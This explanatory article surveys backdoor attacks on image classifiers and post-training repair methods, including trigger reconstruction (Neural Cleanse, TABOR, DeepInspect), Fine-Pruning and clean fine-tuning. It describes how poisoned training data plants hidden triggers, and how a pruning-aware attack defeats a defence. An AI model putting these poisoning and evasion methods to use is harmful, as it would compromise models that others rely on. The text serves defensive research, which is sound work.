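# Removing backdoors from neural networks by reconstructing triggers and modifying weights

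## What a backdoor is and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose. Anyone who downloads a trained model, or pays another company to train one, may receive a network with a backdoor. Ordinary testing will not expose the backdoor, because an ordinary test set contains no triggers.

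Since about 2018, researchers have developed methods for repairing such a network after training. Many of these search for a change to the input that has the same effect as the unknown trigger, then alter the weights (the network's trained numerical parameters) that respond to it. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

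The standard example is the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in *BadNets* (2017). They copied a random share of the training images in MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They brightened one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained a network on the enlarged set. The share of altered examples is called the poison rate.

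Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. On the altered copies, the digit's shape suggests its true label, not the one the attacker assigned, while the bright corner always predicts the attacker's label. The easiest way to fit all the data is therefore to classify the digit by its shape when the corner is dark and to give the attacker's label when the corner is bright. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

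They repeated the attack on American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network misclassified a photograph of it with 95% confidence.

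In one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that a defender might find and remove such neurons. But the backdoor partly survived training on a new task. After the team retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, the network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger.

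### Triggers, from patches to warps

A patch is easy to write down. Let $x$ be the image, $p$ the pattern and $m$ a mask, a grid of numbers that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image is

$$x' = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. To reconstruct a trigger of this kind, a defender needs to find only a small $m$ and a $p$. Later attackers made the task harder.

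Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the pattern over the whole image. Their attack, which later papers call Blend, mixes an image $x$ with a second image $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, to give $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. A small $\alpha$ keeps the pattern faint in the training data, and the attacker can raise it at test time to make the attack work more often. In a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned examples were enough to make the model classify more than 80% of blended faces as the identity the attacker wanted.

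Later attacks used fainter triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) describes two. The first hides a message in the lowest bit of each colour value, a change too small for the eye to see. The second uses optimisation to find a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, with a penalty on the trigger's size to keep it inconspicuous. Later tests of defences include versions of this second attack, called l0-inv and l2-inv.

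*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger, rather than an added pattern. It draws random displacements for the points of a coarse grid, interpolates them smoothly to every pixel, and applies the same warp to every poisoned image. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong on 28% of the WaNet trials, but on less than 8% for each of four older triggers. The first networks trained this way learned pixel-level traces of the warping procedure, and Neural Cleanse, an early defence that reconstructs a candidate trigger for each class, could detect the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other, random warps and correct labels. This "noise mode" forces the network to respond only to the chosen warp.

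All of these attacks apply one fixed recipe to every image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), which the same two researchers wrote a few months before WaNet, instead trains a second network, a generator, to produce a separate trigger for each image. During training, it also pastes triggers onto the wrong images and keeps the correct labels, to stop a trigger made for one image from working on another. On ten-class colour photographs, the network assigned 99.32% of images with their own trigger to the attacker's class and correctly classified 88.16% of images with a trigger made for a different image.

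That attacker controls the whole training process, whereas the attacker in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) only needs to add altered images to the training data. An encoder hides a short text string in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. Li, Li and colleagues argue that earlier defences succeeded mostly because every poisoned image held the same trigger, which a defender could recover from the behaviour the images had in common. If they are right, there may be no single pattern that works on every image for a defender to find.

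### What the attacker does with the labels

BadNets is a dirty-label attack. It leaves mislabeled images in the training data, so a person who looks through the data may notice a frog labeled "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to predict for triggered inputs) and keeps their labels.

Simply adding a patch to correctly labelled images barely works as an attack. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. The network can already recognise a bird without the patch, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. They solved this by making the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the patch. They either used a generative model to morph each image slightly towards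 another class, or added a small perturbation computed to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the patch is now easier for the network to learn. A more recent attack, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), moves the trigger into the internal representation of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, so that it enters the training data through synthetic images.

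An all-to-all attack has no single target class. In the digit version by Gu and colleagues, the trigger makes the network label each digit $i$ as $i+1$, and this worked on more than 99% of triggered images. This is a problem for any defence that looks for one class that differs from the rest, because every class is a target.

### The defender's position

The defender has the trained weights and can run and modify the network. In Chai and Chen's (2022) *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, the defender also has a small clean set of trustworthy labelled examples from the original training data or from the same source. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or even whether the network has a backdoor, so a repair method should do little harm to a network without one.

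The problem only makes sense if the clean set is small, because a defender with plenty of clean data could discard the suspect network and train a new one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore assume far fewer examples than retraining would need, and treat 100 images as an extreme case. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 183 defence papers in *SoK*, describe access to some clean data as a standard assumption. It may not hold for a defender who collects images from the same contaminated source as the attacker's victim.

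### Measuring a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. A good repair lowers the ASR with little change in clean accuracy.

Even a perfect repair should usually leave the ASR above 0%. A network with no backdoor ignores the trigger and classifies triggered images by their content, and some of those images belong to the target class. With $c$ equally common classes, about $1/c$ of the images do. If the target is "bird" and a tenth of the test images show birds, an accurate clean network has an ASR of about 10%. An ASR of 0% would mean that the network misclassifies every bird that carries the trigger, which is a new fault. Chai and Chen therefore count a backdoor as removed once the ASR falls below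 $1.5/c$, or 15% with ten classes.

The floor depends on how the experimenters calculate ASR, though. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, so a clean network scores near 0%. The same should hold for an all-to-all attack, where the attacker's chosen label is always wrong and a clean network gives it only by mistake. A defense that leaves a 9% ASR can therefore have succeeded completely in one experiment but partly failed in another.

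Most of the tests use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each a 32 by 32 pixel colour image from one of ten classes, such as airplane, bird and frog. GTSRB has a little over 39,000 training and 12,630 test images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, so random guessing would be right about 2.3% of the time. Both datasets are small by current standards. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about a fifth on the much larger ImageNet-1K. When they re-ran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

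Backdoor tests can vary in many ways, even on small images. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test suite, combines 20 attacks and 32 defences with several poison rates, network designs and datasets, for 11,492 attack-defence pairs. A defence tested against one patch at one poison rate has faced very few of these combinations.

### Searching for a perturbation

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient, the direction of steepest change, to adjust the weights until the loss falls. A defender can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to adjust the image until the loss rises. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back if the total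 change has grown too large, and repeats. The result is an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong.

Whether a change is "too large" depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are common. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3 × 3 patch that shifts its 27 numbers by 1 has an L1 norm of 27 and an L2 norm of about 5.2. If the same total change is spread evenly over the whole image, the L1 norm is still 27, but the L2 norm falls to about 0.5. An L2 limit just high enough to allow the patch therefore also allows a much larger total change, if that change is faint and spread out.

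The perturbation in this procedure fits one image, and the next image needs a fresh search. A BadNets trigger is different because the same patch works on everything. The closer analogue is a universal perturbation, one change that makes the network err on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a vector $v$ that satisfies

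$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\ne \hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class the network assigns to $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of the change and $1-\delta$ is the share of images it must fool.

The first difficulty for trigger reconstruction is that networks without backdoors can also have universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found them in all six that they tried. Changes of at most 10 on the 0–255 colour scale altered the predicted class of between 78% and 94% of unseen images. The perturbed images also tended to collect in a few dominant classes, much as triggered images collect in a target class. So a defender who finds a universal perturbation has not necessarily found a trigger, or even evidence of one.

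Training against such perturbations does not eliminate them either. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on images that carried ten of them, they could still find a new perturbation that fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7% before the training.

### Search and repair as one problem

A defender can join the search and the repair in a single min-max problem: choose the weights that make the loss as small as possible under the worst perturbation that a search can find. Mądry and colleagues use this form to protect networks against adversarial examples, with a separate perturbation for each image. Zeng and colleagues adapt it to backdoors by requiring one perturbation for the whole clean set:

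$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are the $n$ clean images and their correct labels, $L$ is the loss, and $C$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The inner maximization searches for a trigger, and the outer minimization changes the weights so that this trigger stops working. The inner search pushes images away from their correct labels rather than towards the attacker's target class, because the defender does not know which class that is.

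If the loss at the solution is close to zero, no single pattern within the limit can fool the network when added to the clean images. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the clean images at hand, of which there may be very few, and only changes that add the same $\delta$ to every image. A WaNet warp moves existing pixels, so the change it makes depends on the image, and no fixed $\delta$ reproduces it exactly.

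The inner search can also perturb the network's weights instead of its input, and the outer step can leave $\theta$ unchanged and apply a mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1 to shrink the suspicious ones. Some defences have no inner search. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that have low activations on clean images and then trains the network a little further. Methods therefore differ in what they search for, if anything (a trigger or a perturbation of the weights), and in what they change (whole neurons, individual weights through a mask, or all the weights through further training).

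## Neural Cleanse: a reconstructed trigger for each class

A defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests every class. For each one, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all clean images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target. Its patch is then a rough copy of the trigger, which the defender can use to repair the network.

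### The search

The search starts from the same patch formula as a BadNets attack, but now the mask $m$ and the pattern $p$ are unknown. For a candidate class $t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

As before, $f_\theta$ is the network, $L$ is the loss and the $x_i$ are the $n$ clean images, but the weights $\theta$ now stay fixed. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ can also take values between 0 and 1, which mix the pattern with the original pixel. The last term is the L1 norm of the mask, also called the mask size, which is 16 for an opaque 4 × 4 patch. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

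A high $\lambda$ shrinks the mask until the patch stops working, and a low one lets it spread over the image. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as $t$. As a result, the search normally finds a working "trigger" for every class, even in a network with no backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in the image-and-text model CLIP, reports that Neural Cleanse produced triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored classes. Because the success rate doesn't distinguish the two, the defender has to rely on the size of the mask.

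### Why a backdoored class needs a small mask

To turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, a patch must outweigh everything in the image that suggests a stop sign. Here a single patch must do this for images of every other class too. In a clean network, that usually means covering a good deal of the picture. In a backdoored network, the attacker has already trained in a shortcut, and the attacker's own trigger is one solution to the search. Wang and colleagues write the argument as

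$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\ \le\ |T_t|\ \ll\ \min_{i\ne t}\ \delta_{\forall\to i},$$

where $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ is the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target class $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger.

The first inequality almost follows from the definition of a backdoor, as long as the trigger works on nearly every image. The second is less certain because it assumes that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice and that no other class has a small universal perturbation.

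Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks. Four had BadNets backdoors, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. One of these classified MNIST digits, one classified GTSRB traffic signs, and two recognised faces, from the YouTube Face (1,283 people) and PubFig (65 people) datasets. The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognised the faces of 2,622 people. Their backdoors were made with Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons and then retrains the network.

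In the BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. On traffic signs its mask size was 14.7, against 16 for the original. On PubFig it was 171 against 576, because the search drops any pixels that the backdoor does not need. The Trojan triggers were reconstructed less accurately. The reconstructed patches were in a different part of the image, looked different and were much smaller (311 against 3,481 for Trojan Square), but they still worked on more than 97.5% of images. The search therefore finds a trigger that activates the backdoor but may not be the one the attacker used, which matters for the repairs.

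### The outlier test

The defender now has one mask size per class and needs to decide whether any is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. They multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution. If $s_t$ is the mask size for class $t$, its anomaly index is

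$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j-\mathrm{median}(s)|}.$$

They flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 95, 98, 100, 102, 103, 97, 101, 99, 104 and 30. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 69.5, and their median is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 3.7. The last class scores 69.5 / 3.7, or about 18.8, and no other class scores above 1.3. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the last class would score only about 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

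All six infected networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had indexes below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 classes in the infected YouTube Face network and one in Trojan Square. False alarms are not surprising with so many classes, since if mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance. The normal distribution is only a rough guide, however, because the clean version of the YouTube Face network produced no false alarms. Repairing the wrongly flagged classes along with the real target reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

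Now suppose the attacker has planted a separate small trigger for each of the ten classes, and the mask sizes are 25, 28, 30, 32, 33, 27, 31, 29, 34 and 30. The median is 30 and the scaled deviation is about 3.0. Even the smallest mask scores only 1.7, so the test passes a network in which every class has a backdoor. This happens because the test compares the classes only with one another and doesn't check whether 30 is a small mask for this kind of image.

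The test can fail well before every class is a target. Wang and colleagues found that it became unreliable on GTSRB once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. On MNIST, it worked with triggers for at most 3 of the 10 classes. With two classes it cannot work, because both values are equally far from the median and each always scores 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) therefore judge each class separately against a fixed threshold.

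All-to-all attacks like Gu and colleagues', in which one patch moves every digit to the next label, pose a different problem. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that sends nearly all images to a given class $t$, but this patch sends only one of the nine other digits there, so the masks may be large for every class. Later experiments confirmed that Neural Cleanse fails on such attacks.

### Three ways to use the reconstructed trigger

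The first is an input filter, which leaves the network unchanged. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on images with the reconstructed trigger than on clean ones. The filter rejects any input that activates the top 1% of these neurons above a threshold. The defender needs clean images to rank the neurons and set the threshold. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks.

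The second is pruning. The defender sets neurons to zero in the order of the same ranking until the network stops responding to the reconstructed trigger. This takes little computation, since the defender only runs images through the network. On traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the ASR close to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. In the YouTube Face network, that layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning it reduced the ASR to 1.6% but lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. In all four BadNets networks, the ASR fell below 1% and accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 points.

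Pruning failed on Trojan Square. With 30% of the neurons removed, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. A real defender would see only the first number and might well conclude the repair had worked. The two triggers activated largely different neurons. Of all the neurons in the top 1% for either trigger, only about a tenth were in the top 1% for both. In the BadNets networks, this overlap was between 58% and 89%.

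The third is unlearning. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data, free of the attacker's triggers, and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these images while keeping the correct labels. They then trained the network on the whole sample for one epoch (a single pass through the data). Training can adjust any weight, so the defender does not have to identify the neurons responsible for the backdoor. As a control, they trained each network on clean images alone.

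| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after unlearning | ASR, before → after unlearning | ASR after training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% → 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% → 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 10.91% |
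| Trojan Watermark | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the control, one pass of training on clean data alone barely weakened the backdoors in the BadNets networks, so the reconstructed trigger must account for nearly all of the repair. The same training removed most or all of the effect of the Trojan backdoors. Wang and colleagues also tried unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, which lowered the ASR to 0% on YouTube Face and 1.41% on PubFig. The 6.70% and 6.09% left after unlearning with the reconstructed triggers are therefore mostly due to imperfect reconstruction.

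These repairs used a lot of clean data. They took a tenth of the training set for GTSRB (about 3,500 images) and YouTube Face (more than 37,000), and all 5,850 training images for PubFig. Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data made little difference to unlearning, and that detection also worked with half of the test set. But half of the GTSRB test set is more than 6,000 images, far more than the 100 that Zeng and colleagues later used as their extreme case.

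Search and repair are separate steps, and each normally runs once. The search finds a trigger for the original weights. Unlearning then changes the weights while the trigger stays fixed, without checking whether a slightly different patch would now work.

The Neural Cleanse team planted nine white-square triggers in a traffic-sign network, each in a different position and all with the same target class. One round of search and repair removed only one of the nine. After three rounds, every trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%.

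### What DeepInspect and TABOR changed

Two other methods from 2019 also reconstruct a trigger for each class but search for it differently. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) needs no clean data. It first makes substitute images by model inversion, which adjusts an input until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. It then trains one generator network to produce a trigger for any given class from random noise and the class label. Training favours triggers that fool the suspect network and penalises those whose L1 norm exceeds a set limit. Finally, *DeepInspect* applies a version of the same outlier test.

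DeepInspect uses a single generator for all the classes, which saves time when there are many. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on the ten classes of MNIST, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. To repair each network, Chen, Fu and colleagues trained it for ten epochs on the substitute images, some of which carried generated triggers. On traffic signs, the ASR fell from 98.9% to 8.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.1%. With real clean data, they could reduce the ASR to about 3%.

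They also report that Neural Cleanse missed triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels on traffic signs, while DeepInspect missed none. But they ran both methods on the substitute images for this comparison. When they gave both methods real clean data, the two performed about equally well.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, also search class by class, but they restrict more tightly what a trigger can look like. They noticed that false triggers tended to be very large, scattered across the image, or placed right over the traffic sign, so they added four penalties to the objective. The first two discourage large masks and scattered ones. The third requires the network to give the correct class when the masked area is blank, which rules out patches that work by hiding the sign. The fourth requires the trigger to produce the target class without the rest of the image. TABOR also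 replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the trigger's area, its smoothness and its performance on similar checks.

TABOR's reconstructions were more accurate than Neural Cleanse's, at least for simple shapes. Guo and colleagues measured the overlap between the reconstructed and the real mask with an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. For an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner of a traffic-sign image, the score rose from 0.58 with Neural Cleanse to 0.97 with TABOR. For a Firefox logo on larger photographs, TABOR never scored above 0.42. The method also assumes that the trigger sits in a corner, so if an attacker put it over the main object, the third penalty would count against the correct reconstruction.

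Guo and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors when they varied the trigger's size, shape and position, and that it wrongly flagged a clean traffic-sign network. These findings are hard to reconcile with the original results, since Wang and colleagues had detected white squares of similar sizes on the same dataset. The most likely explanation is that detection depends heavily on how each team trained its networks and set up the search.

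### Where the method stops working

The most obvious limit is computing time, because every class needs its own search. On YouTube Face, each search took 14.6 seconds, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 others chosen at random. For larger networks such as the Trojan ones, they estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days.

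Later work reduced scanning time further. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes K-Arm, a method that keeps switching to whichever class looks most likely to be the backdoor's target, with some randomness so that it does not abandon the right one. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner.

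The amount of computation rises again if the trigger works only on images from certain classes, because the defender must then search every pair of source and target class. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, that is 1,806 searches. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor this way on MNIST but left a fuller test to future work.

The method also assumes a small trigger. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the size of the reconstructed mask no longer stood out from those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. A person would probably notice a patch that large, but a trigger can have a large mask and still be hard to see. A Blend trigger with $\alpha = 0.1$ has a mask value of 0.1 at every pixel, so its mask size on a 32 × 32 image is about 102, more than six times that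 of an opaque 4 × 4 patch. The search may find a more compact pattern that activates the same backdoor, as it did for the Trojan networks, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The repair depends less than the test on the assumption that there are few target classes. When Wang and colleagues gave each of the 43 traffic-sign classes its own trigger, the outlier test was useless, but the search still found the right trigger for each class. Unlearning all of them reduced the average ASR to 2.83%. A cautious defender can therefore skip the test and repair every class, which requires running the search for all of them.

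Neural Cleanse's reconstruction does not help when the trigger is not a fixed patch, as with a WaNet warp or a trigger that a generator makes for each input. Later methods look for such triggers in the network's internal features.

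## Fine-Pruning and clean fine-tuning: repair without a trigger

A defender can also try to repair a network without searching for a trigger. If the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary images don't activate, or on weights that a little more training would overwrite, the clean set should be enough to remove it. This repair is quick and assumes nothing about the trigger's shape.

### Pruning the quietest neurons

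In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues argued that a network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean inputs.

The defender first runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then sets neurons to zero one by one, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy along the way. Pruning stops once accuracy has fallen by a set amount, about 4% in the original experiments. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on the clean set to recover the lost accuracy.

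If the assumption holds, the first neurons pruned are inactive on all inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so the ASR falls while accuracy stays the same. Finally, pruning removes neurons that the network uses to classify clean inputs, and accuracy drops. The defender cannot measure the ASR, so this drop is the only sign that pruning has gone far enough.

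Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network classified the spoken digit $i$ as $i+1$ when the recording contained a noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. In each network, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only after 68–82% of the neurons were pruned. Pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

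The Fine-Pruning paper also describes an attack designed to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, trains the rest on poisoned data, and then puts the removed neurons back with settings that keep them idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only these decoys, because the backdoor now shares neurons with ordinary recognition. In the face-recognition network, pruning weakened the backdoor only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

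Fine-tuning helps in this case because the neurons that carry the backdoor are active on clean inputs, so training can change their weights.

| Network | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after fine-tuning alone | ASR after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
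| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### When the backdoor shares its neurons

Later tests were much less favourable. Zeng and colleagues gave Fine-Pruning 5,000 clean images to repair CIFAR-10 networks trained with a 20% poison rate. In seven of eight attack settings, the ASR stayed above 66%. It was 96.66% for BadNets, 89.78% for Blend, and at least 98.9% for the two invisible triggers (l0-inv and l2-inv) and the two Trojan triggers. The lowest of the seven, 66.46%, was for an all-to-all attack that had started at only 85.02%. Fine-Pruning worked only on "Smooth", a faint trigger designed to leave little trace in the image's frequency spectrum, where the ASR fell to 9.44%. On GTSRB, the ASR after Fine-Pruning was between 40% and 76% in all eight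 settings.

The most likely explanation is that these backdoors shared neurons with ordinary recognition, even though nobody had designed them to. Suppose a neuron's average output is 2 on clean images and 20 on triggered ones. Fine-Pruning ranks neurons only by their average output on clean images, so it treats this one as useful and prunes it late. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can also depend on how strongly a neuron is active, or work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Neural Cleanse ranks neurons by how much the reconstructed trigger changes their output, so it avoids this problem if the reconstruction is good.

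Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) suggest a similar explanation for their results in *Neural Attention Distillation*. In their tests on a small network, the average ASR was 67.00% after Fine-Pruning and 37.36% after fine-tuning alone. They suspect that the last convolutional layer had so few neurons that most of them served both clean classification and the backdoor.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the two steps of Fine-Pruning separately on CIFAR-10. Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points and left the ASR above 97% for seven of eight attacks. Fine-tuning the pruned networks reduced the ASR for Blend to 8.32%, compared with 82.22% after fine-tuning without pruning. Pruning apparently helped in some way other than removing the backdoor's neurons, perhaps by damaging the network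 enough that fine-tuning had to make larger changes. The benefit wasn't reliable, because pruning before fine-tuning raised the final ASR for a clean-label attack from 10.76% to 78.72%.

### Why clean fine-tuning changes so little

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the loss on clean images, and this gradient contains little information about the backdoor. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image contributes nothing to the loss, so its weights receive no gradient. Liu and colleagues say this is why fine-tuning alone fails on ordinary backdoors.

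Shared neurons do receive a gradient, but it is usually tiny because the network already classifies the clean images correctly. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. If $p$ is 0.999, the derivative is −0.001. Nothing in the clean set penalises the network's response to the trigger, so training can leave it in place.

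Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blend backdoor for 100 epochs on a clean 5% of the training data, at the original learning rate. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the size of each neuron's weights hardly changed, and the gradients were no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others. Doubling the clean data reduced the attack success rate only to 77.20%.

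Surprisingly, fine-tuning also works less well when the attacker poisons less of the training data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that it removed most backdoors when at least 10% of the data was poisoned but failed when the rate was lower. At poison rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR over four attacks fell only from 89.94% to 74.36%. They plotted the features that enter the network's final layer and found that, at 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed a separate cluster. Retraining the final layer was then enough to stop the network from assigning those images to the target class. At 1%, their features were mixed with those of genuine target-class images.

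The poison rate alone cannot explain whether fine-tuning works, though. Min and colleagues report that it worked against Blend at 10% poisoning, the same rate at which Zhu and colleagues saw it fail. The two teams used slightly different networks and training settings.

### Neural Attention Distillation

The method of Li and colleagues uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on the clean set and then freezes it. The defender then trains the other copy, the student, on the same images, both to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's internal "attention maps". An attention map adds up the squared activations of all the channels in a layer at each position in the image. It therefore records which parts of the image produce strong activity, but not which neurons produce it. The student's loss is

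$$L\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|_2}-\frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|_2}\right\|_2,$$

where $f_S$ is the student, $A_T^l$ and $A_S^l$ are the teacher's and student's maps after the $l$-th group of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the matching term.

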